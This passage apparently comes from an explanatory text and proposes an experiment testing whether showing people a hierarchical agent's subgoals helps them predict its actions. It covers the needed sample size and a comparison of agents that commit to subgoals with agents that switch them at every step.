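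The experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose seeing true subgoals raised the share of correct predictions from 55 to 70 per cent. If each person answered one question, the researchers would need about 160 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Asking each person four questions would reduce that number, but not to a quarter, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

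The experiment would also be more useful if it compared two versions of the agent, one that can change its subgoal at every step and one that must finish each subgoal before choosing another. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest building a manager that commits to its subgoals for longer, so that its announcements better indicate what the agent will do. The comparison would show how much easier commitment makes an agent to predict, and the agents' scores would show how much it lowers performance.
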